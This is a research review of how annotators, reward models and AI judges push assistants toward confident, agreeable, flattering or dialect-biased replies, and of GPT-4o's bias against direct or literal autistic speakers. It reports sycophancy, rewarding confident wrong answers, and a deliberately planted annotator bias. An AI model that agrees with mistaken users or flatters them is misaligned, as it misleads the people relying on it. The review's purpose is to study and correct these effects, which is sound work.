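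The two findings are compatible because hedges have different uses. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about a fact, while "You might consider" leaves a decision with the listener, which Brown and Levinson would call negative politeness. Annotators can dislike the first kind and welcome the second. The softened comment on the cover letter is mostly the second kind, so the result from Cheng and colleagues is the closest evidence that annotators do prefer it. It is not conclusive, since the researchers compared simple averages, and annotators may have chosen the indirect replies for their greater length or detail.

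### Asking first and answering literally

In HH-RLHF, giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a reply's win rate by 7 points, and the two replies differed in this way in about a quarter of pairs. Movva and colleagues warn that annotators may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn to avoid uncertainty and clarifying questions in general.

Other features suggest that annotators' preferences depended on the kind of question. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to disfavor generic requests to "tell me more" and to favor replies with specific details, a category that included targeted questions. They also tended to favor replies that ended by asking whether the user needed anything else. The 7-point result may not apply to "Shall I delete all twelve?" because that is a targeted question.

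The other datasets show no consistent preference about clarifying questions. Reddit voters favored comments that gave concise advice without asking for clarification by 31 points, yet they marked down comments that asked no follow-up questions. On Chatbot Arena, the features for answering immediately and for asking or adding caveats first both had small negative effects. For autistic users who regard a confirming question as considerate, these averages are a poor guide to how a trained assistant will behave.

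PRISM offers a little evidence about very literal replies. A reply's win rate fell by 32 points when it consisted only of "yes," even with length held constant. Clark's merchants sometimes gave such answers to questions like "Do you close before seven tonight?" But PRISM's participants were mostly discussing opinions rather than asking an assistant to do things, and only 3% of pairs contained this difference. The result shows that participants disliked curt answers, but not how they would have judged a full, helpful reply that interpreted their question literally.

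### Affirmation and tone

Community Alignment's annotators preferred optimistic replies, which present a subject idealistically and leave out criticism of society. Such replies don't necessarily flatter the user, and a reply can praise the user's letter while criticizing the job market. Reddit voters preferred comments that took a critical stance and stressed harms, which those annotators disliked.

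Encouragement also had mixed results. It helped on Reddit, and general emotional support helped in PRISM. In HH-RLHF, good wishes made no difference, and annotators preferred substantive advice to a brief, enthusiastic affirmation by 6 points. In Community Alignment, a focus on emotions and empathy lowered the win rate by 5 points. Cheng and colleagues, who looked only at personal advice, found more reassurance and empathy in the preferred replies, but no difference in how often preferred and rejected replies accepted the user's view of the situation. In that setting, annotators seem to have liked a warm manner without preferring uncritical content.

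Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also compared the datasets directly on 12 descriptions they chose, such as "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice." A language model applied these descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Informal, expressive language raised the win rate on Chatbot Arena but lowered it in PRISM, where it had the largest negative effect of the 12. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF.

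This could mean that the groups have different norms, but it could equally reflect what they were doing. The same person might enjoy emojis while testing chatbots for fun and find them offensive in an answer about abortion. The replies they judged also differed, and an informal comment by a Reddit user may be funnier than a model's attempt at one. Researchers would need to show both groups the same pairs of replies to find out whether the people differ.

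Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, so the setting in which preferences were collected matters as well as who gave them. Adding more Chatbot Arena votes to the mix could make an assistant chattier even if annotators had the same tastes across all the datasets.

### Agreement with the user

The best-known audit of whether preference data rewards affirmation measured agreement with what users already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 qualities, including truthfulness, politeness and empathy, then estimated how each quality affected annotators' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted choices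 even better, which fits the evidence that annotators disfavor expressions of doubt.

The effects were modest, since no single quality changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful replies. The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so some annotators who chose replies that agreed with the user may have been rewarding accuracy rather than flattery.

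Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or of some other kind, and rated each reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the claim. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

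| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Community Alignment's small gap partly reflects how rarely its replies differed in agreeableness. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only about 52% in Community Alignment, so its annotators showed little preference for agreement even when they had a choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' role may explain this. Chatbot Arena's visitors pick the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a study about values.

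The next table divides the gaps by the kind of claim. A dash marks a combination with too few examples.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
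| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | – | – | −7.7 |

HH-RLHF's annotators favored agreement with a user's moral or interpersonal claim much more when the claim was contested than when it was wrong. Chatbot Arena's annotators favored agreement most in this table when such a claim was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged users who were wrong about a moral question, and more clearly preferred responses that challenged users' unsupported claims about themselves.

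The researchers also marked each reply for inappropriate agreement, meaning that it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Preferred replies received this mark only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were less likely to make the opposite mistake of challenging a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of assistants that wrongly correct people.

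These results depend heavily on which language model did the grading. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models, the gaps stayed positive in all three datasets, at 7 to 10 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points in Community Alignment. But any two graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54–61% of reply pairs, so the overall direction is more trustworthy than the figure for any one kind of claim.

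Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story in which annotators like flattery and so teach it to models. The 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues is still a reason not to dismiss that story completely, because it found that replies matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred even when truthfulness was held constant. GPT-4's judgment of which reply was more truthful was no doubt imperfect, so some of the apparent effect of agreement may be due to accuracy. Both audits support a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, but neither shows how much of it annotators would defend on reflection.

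Annotators who prefer honest correction in principle may still reward agreement with a false claim because they don't know it is false. Sharma and colleagues gave crowdworkers pairs of replies to common misconceptions, one explaining the mistake and the other arguing persuasively that the user was right. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

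Annotators usually preferred the agreeable reply more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, even if the claim was valid. On Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points with these users and 13.4 with users who seemed open to disagreement. This matters for autistic users if a grader, annotator or assistant mistakes their directness for a closed mind. Someone who writes "The second paragraph is fine" simply to state an opinion could then receive reassurance instead of the criticism they would have welcomed.

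Annotators may reward affirmation most clearly in personal advice, but the effect there is also limited. The later version of the advice study, *ELEPHANT* (2026), again concludes that preference data rewards replies that protect the user's self-image too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences *ELEPHANT* found between preferred and rejected replies as small.

### Where annotators part ways

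Averaging preferences can hide deep disagreement among annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what annotators disagree about, using the individual judgments behind two datasets that had published only combined ones. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference.

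The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labeled their likely causes. Many had more than one.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
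| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement came from style or from ambiguous requests, not from annotators' mistakes. Style here mainly means length and layout. The researchers had no separate category for directness, hedging or praise, so some of those differences may be counted under other categories. In their example of a disagreement about length, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift. One reply discusses a long list of factors, while the other briefly says that it depends on the person. An annotator who chose the longer reply may have wanted more detail or disliked "it depends."

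The row for ambiguous requests is the closest these audits come to measuring literalness. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," which is a database program. One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both replies follow the instruction, so annotators have to decide what the user meant by "pretend." About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset involved a choice like this.

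Movva and colleagues also measured disagreement by estimating each Community Alignment annotator's preference for each feature and how widely those preferences varied. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs in place of bulleted lists. Overall, they disliked paragraphs by a wide margin, but an estimated 18% preferred them. A focus on emotions and empathy was among the least divisive features, with an average effect close to zero and little variation around it. Because Community Alignment's replies have a fairly uniform style, this is weak evidence that people agree about how warm an assistant should be.

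Some of the variation followed demographic lines. Preferences for paragraphs or lists differed by age, education and gender. Preferences about whether drafted text should follow an outline or a letter template differed by country, as did preferences for traditional, cautious choices and for careful preparation before acting. The listed feature closest to directness was a preference for concrete suggestions over replies that turned the question into an ethical or social critique, and its strength varied with annotators' education.

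Movva and colleagues report the statistical significance of each of these group differences, but not which group preferred what or by how much. In a dataset this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

The dataset records annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics, but not autism, so the researchers could not test whether autistic annotators differ from others. Any difference would barely show in the averages. In the invented pool of annotators for the cover letter, the 5% minority's strong preference for bluntness reduces the softened comment's advantage only from 40 points to 34. Estimating each annotator's preferences separately might reveal a few people who consistently choose the blunt comment, just as it revealed the 18% who prefer paragraphs, but it would not show whether those people are autistic.

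## Controlled tests of reward models

An audit of preference data can show that annotators tended to reject replies that expressed doubt, but those replies may also have been vaguer, shorter or wrong. Experiments on reward models avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time. Researchers write two versions of a reply with the same content, such as a correction with and without "I think," and compare their reward model scores. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so a consistent gap in the scores indicates how an assistant's manner will shift.

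Controlled tests have found that reward models heavily penalize expressions of doubt and often favor vague replies that people reject. Some also give lower scores to replies in African American English. It is harder to tell whether annotators are responsible, because a reward model also takes on tendencies from the language model it is built on, and AI judges may have supplied some of its training data.

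Changing only one feature of a text is difficult. Softening a comment, for example, also adds words, and a language model that does the rewriting leaves traces of its own style. To control for the model's style, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite a reply to add a feature, such as flattery, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so both contained the model's habits.

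### Doubt

Tests of hedging began with an attempt to explain why language models state higher confidence in their answers after preference training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from RewardBench, a standard test set in which one reply to each message is known to be better, and added a line to each reply giving a confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of a reply differed only in this line, reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher stated confidence, even if the reply was bad. When the better reply stated low confidence and the worse reply stated high confidence, the models chose the worse reply much more often than they had without the added lines.

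People rarely end an answer with "Confidence: 9," so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested more ordinary wording. They gave five reward models answers to reasoning and knowledge questions in two forms: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". If *r* is the reward, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty, they argued that a good reward model should follow this order:

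*r*(C) ≥ *r*(C + U) ≥ *r*(I + U) ≥ *r*(I)

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated without doubt, although a direct wrong answer should score lowest and a direct correct answer highest. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained with these models would score higher by dropping its hedges, even the necessary ones.

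The researchers could partly repair this without retraining. A reward model represents each reply internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, *p*, along which the model registers hedging. They then removed that direction from the list *h* for any new reply before the model computed its score:

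*h* after removal = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *p* has length 1, *p* · *h* measures how far the reply lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, all five models penalized hedging less. They still favored direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly when no answers were hedged, and favored hedged answers on questions they had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on a broader test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

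The same technique worked less reliably on stated confidence. The researchers had each reward model choose between "low," "medium" and "high" confidence labels and measured how well its choice correlated with whether it had the right answer. Completely removing the relevant directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for confidence already reflected something about its accuracy, and complete removal discarded this information along with the bias. Removing half as much left its correlation at 0.35.

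These tests concern doubt about facts, not tactful suggestions such as "You might consider." Fein and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the same pairs. The reward models' large penalty for doubt looks exaggerated compared with the mild dislike of doubt in preference data, but people who do not know the answer might also choose a wrong answer stated confidently over a correct one stated with doubt.

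### Vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, with those of people. For each of five features, they prepared 100 questions with a pair of replies to each. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the models' choices. The questions used to test flattery contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The table covers four of the features.

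| Feature added to the reply | How often reward models chose it, compared with people | Pairs on which reward models and most people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About as often | 13% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often | 41% |
| Jargon | Much more often | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Much more often | Over 50% |

The reward models favored lists about as much as people did, but they favored jargon and vagueness more than people did. In a sample of the training data, when only one reply had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have arisen because technical replies were better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. A vague reply here is one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so the result for vagueness is not about phrases like "I think."

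People chose the flattering reply about half the time, so a coin toss would disagree with them on 50% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with them on 41%, so they had learned roughly how often people choose flattery but little about when they choose it.

The researchers also asked three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to choose between the replies. These AI judges did worse, choosing the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced annotators with judges like these could end up with a more flattering assistant.

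Fein and colleagues tested a different kind of sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing one internal direction did not solve this, because it also made the models less likely to favor correct suggestions. Unlike hedging, agreement seems hard to separate from signs of a good reply, which makes sense if annotators often reward agreement because the user is correct.

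Retraining can also make reward models disagree with people more. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra examples in which the reply with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models had not been overrating these features. A developer who assumes that a reward model overrates flattery, without checking what people choose, could make the model less accurate at predicting their choices.

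### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked which groups of people reward models resemble. The study gave seven open reward models 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with each possible answer as a reply. It turned each model's scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 demographic groups had answered. For a question with *N* ordered answers,

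match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages ÷ (*N* − 1))

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's percentages would have to move to reproduce the group's. A match of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical. The study applied a similar measure to PRISM's participants.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 among PRISM participants. But the models tended to rank groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and supporters of different parties (0.83), and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The closest matches included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective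 did not overcome these differences.

The best-documented annotator pools were highly educated, so we would expect a different pattern if reward models simply absorbed their annotators' opinions. However, those pools did not necessarily supply the data for these seven models. The measure may also explain part of the pattern, because a reward model that gives similar scores to every answer will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, even if it has learned nothing about that group. A reward model could also match a group's views on politics or family life without matching its views on how to soften a criticism.

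### African American English as a test case

Dialect is closer to conversational manner, because researchers can change it while leaving most of the content alone. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 messages from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream American English.

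The reward models' accuracy at identifying the better reply fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly favored a refusal in the mainstream version, but when the message became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favored the reply that gave the number.

All 17 models also scored translated replies lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Even when the user's message was in African American English, every model scored mainstream replies higher, so training on these scores would push an assistant away from the user's way of speaking.

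The result did not hold for text written by people. Mire and colleagues compared reward model scores for 2,365 passages of African American English, mostly tweets, with scores for mainstream versions by human translators. Nine models scored the African American English higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These passages were an odd test of a reward model because they were not replies to anything. The replies, however, were translated by a program, and speakers of the dialect rated the output of one part of it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have been penalizing awkward text as well as dialect.

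In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) kept the reply fixed and changed the dialect of the user's message. Across ten reward models, the effects were small and depended on the task. Scores were higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna," scored higher in isolation than words that appeared only in the mainstream texts, so the reward models do not simply penalize dialect words.

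These studies come closest to measuring how reward models mark down a speech community's style, but their clearest evidence comes from machine-translated replies. It is also unclear whether speakers want chatbots to use their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some speakers may therefore prefer that dialect replies score lower, but they don't benefit when reward models are less accurate on their messages.

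The comparison with autistic communication is limited because the dialect tests change grammar and spelling. A comment such as "The second paragraph repeats the first. Cut it." is already in mainstream English, but a reward model might penalize its directness, which none of these tests varied.

### Planting a known bias

Reward models could have picked up these habits from annotators, but tests of finished models cannot establish that. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) instead gave simulated annotators a known bias and measured how much of it reached a trained language model.

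In one experiment, each reply in a public dataset ended with a signature, a first name that signals gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators chose between replies based partly on quality and partly on a liking for certain names. On average, this liking was strong enough to turn an even choice into a 73% preference. Before preference training with DPO, the language models signed with each kind of name about half the time. Afterward, they assigned a probability of 96–99% to the favored names.

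A third of the simulated annotators had the opposite preference on race, but this made little difference to the outcome. When two replies differed only in the name, annotators chose the one with the majority's preferred name about 67% of the time, the same rate as for the softened comment in the invented cover letter pool. The smaller of the two main models still gave that reply a 99% probability of winning. This experiment is good evidence that amplification can happen in real training as the theory describes, at least for a feature as simple as a name.

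A preference in the data does not always have such a large effect. The researchers also trained models on the choices of 227 real annotators in MultiPref, who favored longer replies and replies with formatting about equally. Training made the smaller model's replies 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third. The share of its replies with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error. An audit that found equal preferences for the two features would not have predicted this difference.

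Ferrara and colleagues removed 81–95% of the planted shift by adding a term to DPO for the annotators' bias toward a named feature. They also proved that one cannot tell from the choices alone whether annotators share a bias toward the feature or the feature makes replies better. Someone has to make that judgment, which is much easier for a signature than for a softened criticism.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) altered a growing share of choices between job recommendations to fit a gender stereotype, then used the resulting reward models to select replies for training. With ordinary reward models, more bias in the choices led to more stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which the training did not include, so a habit learned from one kind of request can affect replies to others.

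The bias hardly spread when the reward was a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item that could express which jobs should go to women. A rubric can block an annotator bias this way only if none of its items can express that bias. Many rubrics include items such as warmth or tact, so a bias toward softened comments could easily affect the reward through them.

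### What the base model contributes

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model and keeps some of that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between the values of reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities the pretrained models already assigned to words. When they trained their own reward models on the two bases with the same source and amount of preference data, the differences persisted, so the annotators' choices cannot have caused them.

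Two of the larger reward models tested by Fein and colleagues had the same training but different base models, and they sided with a mistaken user in 24% and 31% of cases. Another model had the same Llama base as the 31% model but different training, and it did so in 58% of cases. Training made more difference than the base in this comparison, but the comparison is rough because it covers only three models, and each was tested only on questions it could answer unaided.

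Some associations with a dialect seem to be much harder to change. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured which personality traits and jobs language models associate with the writer of a text in African American English versus standard English. They tried three methods of preference training on Llama 3, and tried DPO on a second base model and with other datasets. None changed the overall pattern much. They also trained on a version of HH-RLHF translated entirely into African American English, which shifted the associations somewhat but left the pattern in place. The translated data kept the original annotators' choices, so this did not test what speakers of the dialect prefer.

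A small, informal experiment trained a separate copy of a very small language model on the choices of PRISM participants in each of four countries, using about 600 pairs of replies per country, all from conversations on neutral topics. None of the copies became reliably closer to its own country's opinions on unrelated survey questions. The American and British copies differed slightly in punctuation and vocabulary, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results suggest that a few hundred ordinary choices do not give a model an obvious national style, but with so little data and such a small model, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

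Reward models may also learn the style of other language models. Fein and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with how typical a reply was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. Since language models write most of the replies that annotators compare, a reward model could learn to favor a familiar machine style that no group of people uses.

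### Rubrics and AI judges

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether an AI judge could create sycophancy without any human choices. From 3,602 values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A language model wrote one rubric to promote each value and another to promote its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric promoting social harmony called for rewarding replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

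The researchers trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric and tested it on messages in which users made questionable claims. With rubrics that promoted the values, the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics. Every value had a higher rate than its opposite, and the overall gap of 2.95 percentage points grew throughout training. The gap for supportiveness reached 5.98 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, so promoting the values raised it by only about 2 points.

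Even this modest figure probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some gaps were in the opposite direction. The model also left more than a third of the claims unchallenged under a neutral judge, so most of its sycophancy cannot have come from the rubrics.

Rankings depend on which model is judging as well as on its instructions. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank replies according to the same document, the constitution Anthropic wrote for its assistant Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They estimated that sycophancy raised a reply's ranking when Google's Gemma was the judge, had almost no effect with Alibaba's Qwen and lowered the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

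### How much to attribute to annotators

No experiment measures how much annotators, base models, instructions and AI judges each contribute to an assistant's manner, and their contributions probably differ from habit to habit. Annotators are clearly a major cause of longer replies, since real annotators favored length and training on their choices produced it. Annotators most likely had a mild dislike of expressions of doubt, which reward models then exaggerated, although nobody has compared the two on the same hedged answers.

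Annotators are less to blame for vagueness, because people reject vague replies when the alternatives are otherwise similar. Overall, the reward models choose flattery no more often than people do, so if an assistant flatters more than people want, the excess may come from an AI judge or from amplification in later training. Base models are probably important for dialect, since Elle found that pretrained models were already worse at predicting text in African American English than the same content in standard English. Mire and colleagues also point to how little African American English the preference datasets contain, which is a fault in the material annotators were given and not necessarily in their taste.

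Almost all the evidence on the effect of instructions comes from AI judges. None of these experiments gave the same human annotators two different sets of instructions and compared the resulting models, so it is unclear how much of annotators' apparent preference for politeness comes from following guidelines.

None of the experiments varied annotators' neurotype either. The simulated annotators differed only in how much they liked names, and the human groups differed by country or demographic category. If a reward model penalized blunt comments, a developer could draw several plausible explanations from these experiments, only one of which would be non-autistic annotators' taste.

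## Audits of assistants and reports from autistic users

Researchers have studied how finished assistants handle autistic communication by having them judge or write conversations and by collecting autistic users' accounts of them. The findings seem to conflict. In the main audit, the assistant usually faulted the direct or literal speaker, yet many autistic users value assistants for their patience and for explaining what other people mean.

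### Who should improve their communication

Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, tested GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used language models. They had it write 300 two-message dialogues in which the second speaker is direct or literal. An autistic team member and two autistic advisers then revised the dialogues to make them closer to how autistic people communicate.

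In a third of the dialogues, the second speaker answers an indirect request literally. When the first speaker asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?", the second replies, "Yes, I checked." In another third, the second speaker takes a figure of speech literally, responding to "His words cut like a knife" with "Is anyone bleeding?" In the rest, the second speaker makes a blunt remark. When the first speaker is thinking of taking up photography, the second says, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

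The researchers showed GPT-4o one dialogue at a time, told it to act as a communication expert and asked which person needed to improve their communication. It could choose either speaker, both or neither, and had to explain its choice. It judged every dialogue four times: with no further information, when told that one speaker was autistic, when told to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance," and when told both. Neurodiversity is the idea that autism and similar conditions are natural human variation, not defects. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose only the direct or literal speaker.

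| What the second speaker did | No additions | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity-informed stance requested | Both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered an indirect request literally | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Took a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Made a blunt remark | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

In almost all the remaining cases, GPT-4o chose neither speaker. It hardly ever faulted both speakers or suggested that the first should have asked more clearly or avoided a figure of speech. This one-sidedness is better evidence of a norm than the high percentages are. A judge with no opinion about autism might reasonably want a fuller answer than "Yes, I checked", which leaves the first speaker without the information they wanted. But a judge who saw misunderstanding as two-sided, as Milton does, would often ask both people to change.

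GPT-4o's explanations described some literal answers as "technically correct" but "unhelpful," and sometimes claimed that the second speaker was deliberately ignoring a figure of speech. The explanations were more favorable when they treated a literal reply as a joke. For example, GPT-4o described "Should she be careful not to cut herself?" as a witty reply to "She has a sharp tongue."

Its reaction to blunt remarks depended on the subject. It accepted a flat refusal of a beach trip from someone who disliked sand and the ocean, but faulted someone who told a hopeful beginner that chess is slow and that most people lose interest. So it seems to have objected partly to the discouragement. The remark about painting also brings up a past failure nobody had asked about, which many readers would find unkind in any wording. The 77% figure therefore reflects reactions to both direct phrasing and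 what the speaker chose to mention. This may be why GPT-4o still faulted 53% of blunt speakers under instructions that almost eliminated its objections to literal speakers.

The direct or literal speaker always spoke second, and no dialogue had an ordinary reply, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o would fault the second speaker after such a reply. People didn't judge the same dialogues either, so GPT-4o may have been harsher or more lenient than non-autistic readers.

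Most of the reductions were statistically significant, but mentioning autism alone made no significant difference for blunt remarks. GPT-4o sometimes used the extra information to criticize the second speaker. It wrote that the first speaker might be the autistic one and so need a more detailed or gentler reply. In other cases it wrote that neurodiversity-informed communication "emphasizes sensitivity and the value of positive reinforcement," then criticized the blunt speaker for lacking them.

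Telling the model to take a neurodiversity-informed stance comes close to telling it which answer the researchers want. Still, the fall from 76% to 9% for figures of speech shows that GPT-4o could treat a literal reading as legitimate when asked to, though it applied the more common standard by default.

Haroon and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to patterns in GPT-4o's training data, but they tested only the finished model, so their experiment cannot show where in training the bias arose. With an open model, researchers could see when the bias appears by giving the same dialogues to the pretrained version and to the version after each later stage.

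An AI judge used in training that faulted blunt replies as often as GPT-4o faulted blunt speakers could pass that standard to a new assistant even if no human annotator shared it. Haroon and colleagues also warn that a model used to score job interviews could mark down an applicant whose answers were direct but correct.

The version of GPT-4o in the audit dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026, so the percentages in the table may no longer describe leading assistants. The closest work is *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), which measures how replies change when a model's standing instructions mention neurodivergence. It does not measure whom a model faults in a misunderstanding.

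### What the word "autistic" adds

In the first condition of that audit, GPT-4o reacted to how people spoke, without being told that anyone was autistic. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) instead labeled a character as autistic and left the rest of the description unchanged.

Researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to play four college students who had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. The software gave each student a personality, a schedule and a memory of earlier events, and two students could start a conversation when they came near each other. In every run, one student had "autistic" among their traits and the other three knew it. Each of the four took that role in 30 runs, for a total of 120. After every conversation, the model answered questions about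 it from each student's point of view.

When the question did not mention autism, non-autistic students reported difficulties with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with a non-autistic partner 43% of the time. When asked whether the partner's autism had caused difficulties, they said yes only 35% of the time. Yet they said they had treated the partner differently because of autism 77% of the time.

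The model gave the autistic students an odd mix of answers. They reported difficulties caused by their partner not being autistic 76% of the time, but rated how well others treated them at 9.2 out of 10. They rated how differently others treated them because of their autism at only 2.2 out of 10, so they seemed hardly aware of the special treatment the other students described.

In the written explanations, non-autistic students were patient, checked on the autistic student's progress and broke down complex ideas. The autistic student was grateful and sometimes wanted more recognition of their needs. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's explanations reflect an assumption that autistic people are socially dependent on others.

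GPT-4o produced similar stereotypes in a second part of the audit by Haroon and colleagues. It wrote 50 conversations about conflicts between partners, then chose one partner to be autistic and revised each conversation to fit. The autistic partners became logical and practical, but also rigid and bad at expressing emotion. In one case, GPT-4o suggested that a laptop might have been broken in an impulsive reaction to overwhelming feelings.

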